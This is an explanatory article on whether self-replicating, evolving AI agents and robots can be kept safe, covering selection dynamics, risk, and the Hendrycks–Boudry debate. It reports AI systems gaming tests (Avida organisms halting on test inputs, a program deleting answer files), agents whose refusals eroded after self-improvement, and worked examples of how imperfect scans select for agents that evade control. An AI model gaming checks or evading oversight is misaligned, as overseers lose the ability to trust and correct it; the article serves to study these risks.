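# Whether evolving autonomous machines can be made safe enough to live with

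## What an evolving population of machines is, and what "safe enough" means

An evolving population of machines is a set of machines or computer programs that copy themselves, pass on differences to their copies, and leave more or fewer descendants because of those differences. Biologists have studied the same process in living things since Darwin. Computer scientists have run evolving populations of programs since about 1990, and roboticists have built a few machines with evolved designs. The newest candidates are AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks on their own, because some can now rewrite the instructions and tools they work with.

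A regulator can approve a car model after crash tests on a handful of cars because every car built afterwards is nearly identical to the ones tested. In a population of machines that reproduce with changes, testers can examine the current machines, but those machines may soon have descendants that differ from them and that nobody has tested. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) draw the same contrast with "fixed entities, such as cars" in *Robot Evolution*, and conclude that an assessment has to cover the paths evolution might take as well as the existing robots. Can people reduce the risk from such a population to an acceptable level? How should they set that level, and when should they refuse to release the population near people?

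### The four ingredients

Evolution needs replication, heredity, variation and selection. An imaginary coding agent gets its working habits from an instruction file. It has permission to start more agents on a company's servers, and it writes the instruction file for each one.

Replication occurs when an agent makes a copy of itself. Heredity means that the copy resembles its parent, here because it starts with the parent's file. Variation occurs when the parent edits the file before copying it, changing "run all the tests before handing in the code" to "run the quick tests". Selection is the effect of that difference on the number of descendants. Suppose the company's scheduler gives more server time to agents that finish more jobs. Agents with the quick-test line finish sooner, receive more time and start more copies. If each hasty agent makes three copies before it shuts down and each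 careful agent makes two, then one agent of each type will have 59,049 hasty and 1,024 careful descendants in the tenth generation. At that point 98 per cent of the population skips most of the tests, although nobody at the company decided that it should.

The process stops if any one ingredient is missing. An agent that edits its own file but never copies itself only changes over time. If the edits are lost at every restart, changes can't accumulate. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) note in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* that the computer viruses of the 1980s copied themselves from machine to machine but did not evolve. If the edited line made no difference to the number of copies, it would become common or rare only by chance.

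Software can also inherit more than animals do, because a copied agent can start with everything its parent learned. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, 2026) lists this inheritance of traits acquired during a parent's lifetime as one reason AI could evolve faster than organisms. Another is that an AI system could improve itself by design, without waiting for a useful random mutation. The pace of biological evolution is therefore a poor guide to how long a population of machines stays similar to what was tested.

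### Breeders and ecosystems

Much depends on who, if anyone, decides which systems are copied. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people define success and choose which systems to copy. In an ecosystem scenario, no one chooses, and whatever survives and copies itself in an open environment becomes common. A team that scores fifty variants of the coding agent every Friday, copies the best three and deletes the rest is breeding agents. If the agents instead earned money online and rented their own servers, they would form an ecosystem, because the number of copies would depend on what each lineage could pay for.

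The company with the scheduler falls between these two settings. Its staff wrote the rule that rewards finished jobs, but they left the copying to the agents and never checked which habits the rule favoured. A breeder controls both the criterion of success and reproduction, and can keep the first while giving up the second. A population can also move from one setting to the other through an escape variant, a descendant that can reproduce outside the controls set for the population. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, writing in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), agrees that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, though he and Müller's group disagree about how near the danger is.

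### What people have built so far

Digital organisms, which are small programs that contain the instructions for copying themselves, have all four ingredients. The ecologist Thomas Ray built the first successful system, Tierra, at the start of the 1990s. Ray (1995) describes starting from a single rudimentary ancestor that contained only the code for self-replication. Random bit flips in memory caused mutations, and once the memory was full, a routine that Ray called the "reaper" deleted old or defective programs to make room, according to a summary from Stanford University. Ray set the programs no task. The only pressure was towards rapid copying, Fortuna and colleagues report, and the programs grew shorter over the generations because a short program takes less time to copy. Tierra was thus a small version of the ecosystem scenario, but its programs ran in a machine language that exists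 only on Tierra's simulated computer, which the archive of the arts festival Ars Electronica describes as "effectively a containment facility".

In 1993 Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built Avida, which gave people back some of a breeder's control over selection. An Avida program copies its own code one instruction at a time, with occasional errors at a rate the experimenter sets. It gets extra processor time, and so reproduces faster, when it completes a computation that the researchers have chosen to reward.

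Self-copying of this kind is unusual in the wider field. Engineers often evolve neural networks, for example, but *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024) points out that a separate program copies each network's description and adds the mutations. Switching off that program stops the networks from reproducing.

Robots face a further obstacle because they have bodies. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) distinguishes replication, the copying of genetic information, from reproduction, the making of a new individual. A robot's genetic information (its genotype) is a specification file, which a computer can copy and alter quickly, but a person or machine must then build the robot. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) therefore separates systems that evolve designs in software and build the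 result afterwards from systems in which birth, selection and death all happen to physical objects. The landmarks listed in *Robot Evolution* (2021) show a gradual move towards the physical kind.

| Year | Project | What it achieved | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | GOLEM | Bodies and controllers evolved together in simulation; the team then fabricated the evolved robot | Physical reproduction |
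| 2005 | Molecubes | Robots built working replicas of themselves | Genetic encoding and variation: every replica was identical |
| 2012 | Tadro | Successive generations of swimming robots competed in real hardware | Automated construction: people made the evolving tails by hand |
| 2015 | Modular robots, Cambridge | Semi-automated construction from a genetic code, with tests in hardware | A standing population: one robot existed at a time |
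| 2016 | Robot Baby Project | Offspring of genetically encoded robots joined the others in a shared space | Sensors |
| 2019 | Autonomous Robot Evolution | Hands-free construction of genetically encoded robots with sensors | Reproduction by the robots themselves: a facility builds them |

Only the Molecubes copied themselves, and they could not evolve. The others inherit traits and vary, but need people or a fabrication facility to make the next generation. In 2021 Eiben and colleagues noted that no 3D printer could produce a complete robot with processor, battery, sensors and motors. The practical alternative was a workshop where robot arms combine printed parts with stored ready-made components. Eiben's group still expected the first robots that reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously within a decade.

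Selection in these projects is also artificial. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, calls it "robot husbandry" because people write the measure of fitness and design the first generation. The scale is small. By his account, the Tadro study, which tested how a stiffer backbone helped early fish to swim, used three robots over ten generations, and its genome held two numbers, for the length and flexibility of the tail. He observes that such an experiment can improve a backbone but cannot evolve one in a robot that lacks it. These limits offer some reassurance about today's physical robots, but they result from the cost of building robots, which can fall.

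Software agents have no bodies to build. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, define a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its model parameters, its prompts and memory, its tools or its architecture on the basis of its own experience, in order to do better in future. They write the process as

Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ)

where Πⱼ is the agent as it stands at task j, τⱼ is the record of what it did there, rⱼ is the feedback it received, and f is the procedure that turns all this into the next version. Variation is plainly present. So is heredity, as long as the changes last: *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) uses exactly this test, and counts an update as self-evolution only if later versions of the system start from it.

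In the formula, each agent has only one successor, so there is no replication, and selection amounts to keeping or discarding a change. Other methods maintain many competing variants. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, both cited in The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, improve language models' prompts this way, but developers set the tests and procedures. Gao's group describe evolution without human intervention as an aspiration, and according to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026), most loops of autonomous self-improvement soon level off.

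How close an agent is to having all four ingredients depends on more than its model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point to Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run. To answer the question "Can this system become a lineage?", they would have assessors examine the whole deployment: whether it can start new instances, whether changes persist, how changes arise, what rewards some variants over others, and what access the agent has to browsers, cloud servers or robots. An agent that already revises itself and keeps the revisions might need little more than a cloud account and a reason why some copies get more computing time than others to have all four. Tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves are relevant to what such an agent still lacks.

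### Designing the process that designs the machine

Eiben and colleagues call this approach second-order engineering. Instead of designing a machine directly, as in first-order engineering, people design an evolutionary system, including its genetic code, mutation rules and measure of success, and that system produces the machine. Training a language model is somewhat similar, since developers choose the data and the objective rather than writing the network by hand. But training ends with a particular network that testers can examine before release, whereas an evolving population keeps producing new candidates afterwards.

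Mistakes at the second level are hard to spot from the first. Adami recalled in *Digital Evolution* (2003) that his team would leave an early version of Avida running overnight and find "weird things" in the morning. The program that ran the simulated world had a bug, and the organisms had evolved in a strange direction by adapting to it.

Engineers have one advantage over animal breeders: they can log every genotype and the whole family tree, and they can inspect a new specification and destroy it if it fails a safety test before anyone builds the robot. How much this helps depends on whether inspectors can predict the robot's behavior from its specification.

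### Risk, and three questions about it

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. A coding agent with permission to delete hospital records is a hazard even if it never deletes one. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the simplest measure multiplies the two for each possible outcome and adds up the results. Few people would regard a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of one death as the same risk as a one-in-a-million chance each year of ten thousand deaths, but under this measure both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year.

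Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures have been applied. If backups and access limits cut the yearly chance of losing a set of records from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, the second figure is the residual risk. "Safe enough" means that the residual risk is acceptable, so people have good reason to bear it given what they gain and what the alternatives are. Regulators in some industries turn this judgement into a risk threshold, a set level above which an activity may not start or continue. In an evolving population, an estimate of residual risk can become outdated, because a later generation may have lost a trait that a safety measure relied on.

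Arguments about evolving machines often fail to separate the size of a risk, how well anyone knows it, and who may impose it on whom. Two machines may each have an estimated one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing someone in a given year. The first estimate comes from long service records of identical machines. The second is the midpoint, in powers of ten, of expert guesses that range from one in a hundred to one in a million, so it gives a regulator much less to rely on.

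Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, acknowledge that experts disagree about how much of a threat AI poses, and evolvable AI in particular. They argue that the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because the possibilities include the collapse of human society, and they cite the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration. The Rio text supports less than this. It rules out uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, but it doesn't specify which estimate to believe or how much to give up because of the worst one.

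Even when a risk is small and well measured, there is still the question of who may impose it. A climber who accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of death chooses that risk for herself and gets the climb in return, whereas a company that releases reproducing robots near a village puts the risk on people who may gain nothing from them. Eiben and colleagues apply principles of medical ethics here, including respect for autonomy, justice and the avoidance of harm. They count the loss of control as a harm in itself because it takes away people's say over what happens around them. They also warn of a responsibility gap, where there is a serious risk but no obvious person to answer for it. Reproduction makes consent harder to obtain. Villagers can inspect the first generation before agreeing to it, but their agreement doesn't cover the fiftieth generation or the people in the next valley, who were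 not consulted.

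## How selection produces dangerous machines that nobody designed

At the company with the scheduler, agents that skip their tests spread because they finished jobs sooner, although nobody there wanted such agents. A trait that injures people could spread the same way if it helped its carriers leave more copies. Eiben and colleagues sort the dangers of robot evolution by the part of the process that causes them. Multiplication risk comes from reproduction, maladaptation risk from selection for a task, and domination risk from abilities that emerge without anyone selecting for them.

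### Multiplication, maladaptation and domination

A lineage of machines multiplies as long as its reproduction number, R, stays above one. R is the average number of successful copies each member leaves. If ten robots each build two successors before they wear out, and their descendants do the same, the tenth generation will contain 10,240 robots and the twentieth more than ten million. All of them need space, energy and raw materials, so at some point they start to use up what people nearby depend on. Eiben and colleagues compare this to a locust plague, in which a swarm eats a whole region's crops and causes famine. A single locust is harmless, and the robots could likewise cause this damage without any of them malfunctioning. Physical robots are still far from this point, but copying a program takes only some storage and server time.

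Maladaptation can arise when robots are selected for how well they do a task. Suppose people reward robots for the amount of building stone they collect, and a mutation makes one robot pull stones out of houses. It brings back more than the robots that search the quarry, so it has more offspring, and the habit spreads. Eiben and colleagues give this example and another in which robots cut up car tyres for the rubber. In the most extreme cases, they write, robots could hurt people who get in the way of the task. They call selection "blind" because it favours the traits that work best for the task, regardless of their other consequences.

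Two different faults in a fitness function, the formula that scores each candidate, can lead to such results. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, uses the term negative side effects for cases where the formula describes the goal correctly but leaves out damage done on the way, as when a robot reaches its destination but knocks over an expensive vase. Reward hacking occurs when a robot scores well without achieving the goal. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for each mess it cleans up may make new messes. The robots that dismantle houses are an example of negative side effects. They do deliver the stone, so people who checked only whether the work gets done would miss the problem. To prevent such damage through the formula, people would have to list in advance everything around the robot that they value, which Lehman considers often unrealistic.

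Of the three risks, domination is the least connected to selection. Eiben and colleagues imagine robots that become superior to people intellectually, physically or "emotionally" (meaning stable and consistent). People come to rely on the robots' judgement, and the robots end up arranging human life, perhaps kindly, as a parent decides where a child may go. Nobody gets hurt, but people lose some of their say over their own lives. The argument for this risk is weaker than for the other two because it rests on an analogy, and because people could become just as dependent on a machine designed in the ordinary way. Evolution adds unpredictability. Large evolutionary changes often come from existing features that take on a new function, so a population could acquire an ability that its designers had no reason to expect.

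Eiben and colleagues argue that evolving robots could be dangerous with only the intelligence of animals, because they have bodies that can do physical damage and because they may cooperate. Ants and wasps accomplish together what no single insect could. Many people dismiss warnings about superintelligent AI because they find such a machine implausible or remote, but that objection doesn't apply here. Robots would still find it harder than animals do to sustain themselves and reproduce. Locusts find their food in the field and build their offspring out of it, whereas a robot needs a charged battery and manufactured parts.

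### How an imperfect control selects for escape

People can remove the dangerous variants they find. But if the inspection misses some kinds of variant more often than others, those kinds will make up a larger share of the survivors. When the survivors reproduce, they pass on whatever made them hard to catch, so the population is harder to catch at the next inspection.

Suppose the company finds a million agents running on servers they have no permission to use. Its weekly scan catches and deletes 90 per cent of the ordinary ones, but ten of the million have an accidental difference that lowers their chance of being caught to 10 per cent. Each agent that survives a scan makes five copies of itself and shuts down. An ordinary agent therefore leaves 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 copies on average, and a hard-to-detect agent leaves 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

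| Week | Ordinary agents | Hard-to-detect agents | Total | Hard-to-detect share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,990 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 249,998 | 202 | 250,200 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 62,499 | 4,101 | 66,600 | 6% |
| 5 | 31,250 | 18,453 | 49,703 | 37% |
| 6 | 15,625 | 83,038 | 98,663 | 84% |
| 8 | 3,906 | 1,681,513 | 1,685,419 | 99.8% |

The total falls by 95 per cent in five weeks, and a manager who watched only the total would call the scan a success. By week eight there are more unauthorised agents than at the start, and the scan misses nearly all of them. The hard-to-detect agents already existed before the scan, but without it both kinds would have multiplied fivefold each week and the hard-to-detect kind would have stayed at ten in a million.

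The result depends on the scan missing agents because of an inherited trait. If it missed 10 per cent at random, because some servers were offline, the survivors would be no harder to catch than the agents it deleted, and the population would halve every week until it died out. A scan that caught every variant would leave no survivors to reproduce. A variant that the scan misses must also exist already or arise before the population dies out, which is less likely in a smaller population.

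Antibiotic resistance follows the same course. In a large population of bacteria, a few cells may carry a mutation that helps them survive a drug. The drug kills most of the others, the resistant cells divide, and the infection returns in a form the drug no longer cures. The bacteria do not intend to defeat the drug, and the drug need not have caused the mutation. Machines may be easier to stop than bacteria if they depend on servers or parts that people can withhold, since bacteria find what they need in the patient's body. They may also be harder to stop, because AI systems can improve themselves by design.

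Eiben and colleagues expect something like an arms race, in which people keep adjusting their controls as the robots change. They think robots could conceivably reproduce outside an approved facility, which they call the "Jurassic Park scenario", but consider this very unlikely. They think robots are more likely to stop sharing their operating data. If people remove robots whose records look suspicious, a robot that records less has an advantage. Safe goals built into the first generation may not last, because they can change like any other feature, so someone would have to check that each new robot still has them.

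Inspection can fail because inspectors grow fond of the robots. Eiben's group suggests that big eyes or "lovely" sounds could bring a robot extra energy, permission to reproduce or a reprieve from being switched off. If people hesitate longer before switching off robots with big eyes, big eyes will become more common, even if the robots don't understand why.

### Cases from digital evolution

Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, accidentally selected for digital organisms that could escape his controls. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that he was studying how the organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. He set the system to pause at every mutation, time how quickly the new variant copied itself in a separate test environment, and delete any variant that outpaced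 its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to climb. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. This let them avoid deletion and replicate quickly outside the test.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because the organisms now sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication and sometimes didn't. An organism that performed such a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each family line and deleting, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

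These programs were not aware of being tested. Mutation produced some that halted on particular inputs, and the test deleted the fast replicators that did not halt. This is direct evidence that a test can select for the ability to pass it, but the evidence is limited because the programs could run only inside Avida and the test measured replication speed rather than danger. The main lesson for inspecting evolving machines before release is that Ofria's measurements in a separate test environment misled him, while his measurements along whole family lines did not.

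Taking away an ability can fail too. In another case, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so it could not open or close. They expected that the arm could then only push a small box around. The evolutionary search produced movements that struck the box at an angle that forced the gripper open. The gripper then held the box firmly, and the arm could carry it almost as before.

Many of the cases are examples of reward hacking. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, made a sorting program return an empty list, because the tests did not count an empty list as out of order. Another experiment scored programs on how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files. The test then had nothing to compare and gave every program a perfect score, so a single variant had ended selection for the whole population.

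Competition produced behaviour that harmed others. Sara Mitri and her co-workers gave small robots blue lights and rewarded them for finding food and avoiding poison. When robots had evolved to treat a blue light as a sign of food, some of their competitors evolved to light up beside the poison. In Tierra, where Ray set no task, short programs called parasites appeared that lacked the code for copying themselves and ran their neighbours' code instead. Other programs then evolved immunity, and hyper-parasites evolved that took processor time from the parasites. Because nobody chose which programs reproduced, Tierra is better evidence than most of the other cases for what happens without a breeder.

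Unwanted traits can also be hard to breed out. In the simulation Aevol, researchers let digital organisms evolve a gene for a substance that benefited their neighbours, then raised the fitness penalty for making it. Most populations soon lost the gene. Some kept it through repeated runs because it overlapped in the genome with a gene they needed to live, so mutations could hardly remove one without damaging the other. This trait was helpful, but a harmful trait tied to something essential would be just as hard to remove.

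Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection. It leaves out the experiments that went as planned, so it can't show how often evolution produces such surprises. In most of the cases, the experimenters had set the criterion of success and could usually correct it once they saw the result. None of the programs had to survive outside the test. But simulated worlds can also make evolved robots look safer than they are. As Lehman points out, such worlds nearly always contain only what the task requires, such as walls and a light switch, so a robot in them often has nothing of value to break.

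### Language-model agents that become less safe

More recent experiments involve the kind of agent that companies already use. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call self-improvement that causes unintended harm "misevolution". They tested agents that changed in four ways: retraining their own language model, storing memories, making and collecting tools, and rearranging their workflow, the sequence of steps they follow to do a job.

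In the memory experiment, a coding agent called SE-Agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and wrote down the strategies that had worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful code and compared its answers with and without these notes. In the workflow experiment, a system called AFlow spent 20 rounds trying different workflows and scoring them on programming problems. The researchers compared the best workflow with the single-step one AFlow had started from. In both experiments, they also tried a simple remedy, a written instruction to judge independently of the stored memories or to pay attention to safety.

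| Experiment | Measure | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Nobody had rewarded either system for accepting harmful requests. AFlow's winning workflow looked innocuous. It made three independent attempts at a task and then chose among them. The final step tended to prefer the more detailed answer, which is sensible for a programming exercise but could favor the more harmful answer when the request was harmful. This is maladaptation as Eiben's group uses the term, because the trait that raised the score also caused the harm.

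The decline could be slow or sudden. In a system called Absolute Zero, a language model invents coding tasks and trains itself on them. Shao and colleagues measured its safety every ten steps for 200 steps and saw a gradual fall, even though the data it generated contained nothing openly harmful. A simulated customer-service agent with a growing memory behaved steadily for 50 rounds, so a safety test at that point would have given no warning, but by round 60 its safety had collapsed. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and from then on treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

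Some of the study's figures do not measure decline. In 40 further cases the researchers wrote misleading memories by hand. With these memories, the models acted against the interests of customers or the business in about 72 per cent of cases on average, and without any memories they never did. This shows how much harm misleading experience can do, but agents may rarely acquire such experience by themselves. In the tests of self-made tools, agents created or used tools unsafely in 56 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the model. These tests had no earlier version of the agent for comparison, so they measure carelessness rather than decline. The agents had variation and heredity, but most left no competing descendants. Only AFlow searched through many variants for the one with the best score.

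Safety can disappear even when nothing selects against it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, consider a group of agents that learn only from one another, with no outside correction. They write

I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ)

where π\* stands for human standards of safety, Θₜ is the state of the agents after round t, and I is the amount of information that the agents' state carries about the standards. If each round depends only on the state before it, no round can add information about what people consider safe.

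Chance then removes some of the agents' existing responses. Suppose the agents retrain in every round on N samples of their own output. A response they give with probability p will be missing from all N samples with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. A safe response that turns up once in a thousand outputs will thus be absent from a thousand samples 37 per cent of the time, and in those rounds nothing in the training data reinforces it. Cave fish lost their eyes over many generations in a comparable way, since eyes no longer helped them survive in the dark.

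Wang and colleagues conclude that an isolated society of agents cannot keep evolving and stay safe. The inequality alone does not prove this, because it allows the information to stay the same from one round to the next. To show a decline, they must also assume that responses missing from the training data become less likely afterwards. This is plausible for rare responses, but it means only that safety tends to be lost, not that it must be.

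Their experiment used two small systems built on the language model Qwen3-8B, each run for 20 rounds. In one, an agent wrote questions and another learned to solve them, while both retrained on the results. In the other, agents talked with one another and stored summaries in memory. After each round the researchers applied a standard attack with 50 harmful requests and a truthfulness test with 817 questions. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, the harmfulness of the retrained system's answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1. The system with memory resisted the attack better, but its truthfulness fell more steeply. The starting score of 3.6 means protection was already poor. The researchers ran no comparison group that received outside corrections, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of isolation from that of continued training.

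Further examples come from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one thread, agents contributed details to a plan for destroying human civilisation instead of objecting to it. The threads were selected, with no count of how many others went differently, and posting on a network is very different from reproducing.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to real breeding. It began with one coding agent that could rewrite its own code, although the language model behind it stayed fixed. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from the archive produced a modified version of itself, which joined the archive if it could still edit code. Agents with high scores and few offspring had the best chance of becoming parents, but poor performers could also be chosen. The share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software tasks, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.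 Two comparison systems did less well. In one, the original agent made all the modifications. In the other, there was no archive, so each new version had to build on the latest one.

Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes and found no harmful behaviour. Their results show that selection can quickly change what language-model agents can do, but are not evidence that it makes them dangerous. However, the agents competed on coding alone, and the researchers warn that if the score leaves out safety, the process could amplify misalignment (departures from what people intend) over successive generations.

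They also kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents out of the agents' reach. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two related systems that are built differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides selection with a measure based on clades (an ancestor and all its descendants). Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. In Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), even the procedure for making modifications can be modified. A change to that procedure can affect the variants that every later generation produces, and the people doing the selecting then know less about what they will be choosing from.

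## Whether human control of breeding keeps machines tame

Farmers have long chosen which of their dogs and cattle breed, and the animals have become easier to live with. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over whether people can keep AI systems tame in the same way.

### The case that competition breeds selfishness

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that human control of breeding would not keep machines tame. His premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition between companies and between states will weaken safety measures. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

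He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. A lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for doing this spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves many people jobless. Such a broad definition, which would also cover the power loom, makes the first premise easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming, since an agent that replaces clerks won't necessarily resist being shut down.

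For the second premise, Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, retention and differences in fitness. Retention requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones, as happens when a company imitates a rival's successful product or when developers of web browsers copy one another's features. This lets him apply Darwin's theory to an industry whose products do not copy themselves.

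He gives an example of how competition could favor harmful agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also break the law, so it will sometimes get better results, and other companies will copy it. A developer who builds an unselfish agent doesn't prevent this. Companies may also keep agents because they are hard to remove. When a company makes cuts, it is more likely to keep an agent that has become part of daily operations than one that is easy to switch off.

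Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and nobody can inspect its reasons in the same way. Developers of later language models discovered some of the models' abilities only after release. Developers gave up transparency for performance at each step, but that doesn't show that the later systems were more selfish.

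He also anticipates the objection that people, rather than nature, decide which AI systems to copy. In an appendix, he replies that the choice is largely forced, because a company selects whatever keeps it competitive. By the time it regrets the choice, it may depend on the agent too much to withdraw it. He therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection.

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) complained that this was a string of verbal arguments in a field full of formal models. Even a very small model shows where the argument needs support. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait. When copies are exactly like their parents, it reduces to

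Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies an agent leaves, a bar marks an average, and the covariance, Cov, is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of a company's agents hide their mistakes (z = 1) and half report them (z = 0). If each hider leaves three copies and each reporter two, the hiders' share rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one generation. If customers notice the hiding and each hider leaves only one copy, their share falls to 33 per cent. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases. They ensure that some trait will spread, but whether it is a selfish one depends on what customers reward and what they notice.

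### The reply from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Owners have often killed dogs that bit people, or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are meek as a result. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection in a way that includes breeding, then predicts traits that only blind selection tends to produce.

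To show how much the definition covers, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces. Godfrey-Smith does not sort populations into those that evolve by natural selection and those that don't. He places them along several dimensions, with textbook cases in one region and marginal cases further out. Slime molds, for example, are marginal because they have no clear divide between generations. Boudry and Friederich expect AI development to lie some distance from the textbook cases:

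| Dimension | Textbook Darwinian evolution | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Engineers' deliberate changes, perhaps with some random search |
| Size of the steps | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents, so that family lines branch like a tree | From many sources, including rival companies |
| Selection | Blind | Directed by people with some foresight |

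The last row matters most to them because a population with entirely random mutations can still become tame if people choose the parents sensibly. They call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, which is also the usual test in biology. House cats only partly pass, since most choose their own mates. GPT-4 passes easily because people controlled the development of GPT-5, rather than leaving GPT-4 to copy itself and compete in the wild.

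A population can be less Darwinian in this sense without being less dangerous. Bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a similar possibility, in which a language model works out what it needs to survive and replicate, then finds the code and adds it. Such a system would be less Darwinian than a mouse but probably harder to control.

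Boudry and Friederich argue that breeding does not produce selfishness by default, even in a competitive market. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers, regulators and courts punish failures. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security lapses at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated machines are safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI systems for lethality would have domesticated them too.

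They concede that engineers understand AI's inner workings less well than a reactor's, and that AI has a far wider range of uses, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few known failures such as a loss of coolant. Aviation is also easier to make safe because crashes are public and the people they kill are the airline's own customers. An agent that cheats its owner's competitors may please the owner for years, and the people it harms have no say in whether the owner buys another copy.

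### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accepted the distinction between breeding and uncontrolled evolution in their April 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, but disagreed with others that it was reassuring. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that farmers selected traits that did not affect people's control over the animals' reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which may erode control. Giving more milk does not help a cow escape, but an agent that gets better at finding flaws in software may also get better at finding them in the software that confines it.

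The contrast is too sharp. People have bred dogs for obedience as well as for coats and ears, and the same institute says that breeding made domesticated species more controllable. The history of domestication therefore shows that people can select for tameness, but it includes no case in which they also selected for an intelligence approaching their own. Shepherds wanted sheepdogs to be both clever and obedient, but even the cleverest sheepdogs remained far less intelligent than people.

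Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies with the example of chess computers. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far surpass the best grandmasters but are no harder to control. He argues that a drive for self-preservation or dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The example refutes the idea that every gain in cognitive ability weakens control, but it is less useful for predicting what capable agents will do. As Boudry and Friederich themselves observe, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and developers will have strong incentives to build systems that have one.

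Müller's group also objects that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. Even if the developer selected for docility, platforms may later select for engagement and criminals for the ability to attack. Boudry answers that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of uncoordinated people, and that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one selfish type. He adds that if criminals breed harmful AI, the harm comes from human intentions, much as it does when tobacco companies design addictive cigarettes.

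He is right that selection by many people isn't blind. But a single escaped lineage could be dangerous enough, even without convergence, and more breeders means more careless ones. Breeders with different aims can also share habits. A bank and a games studio may want very different agents, yet both may hesitate to remove one that their staff rely on.

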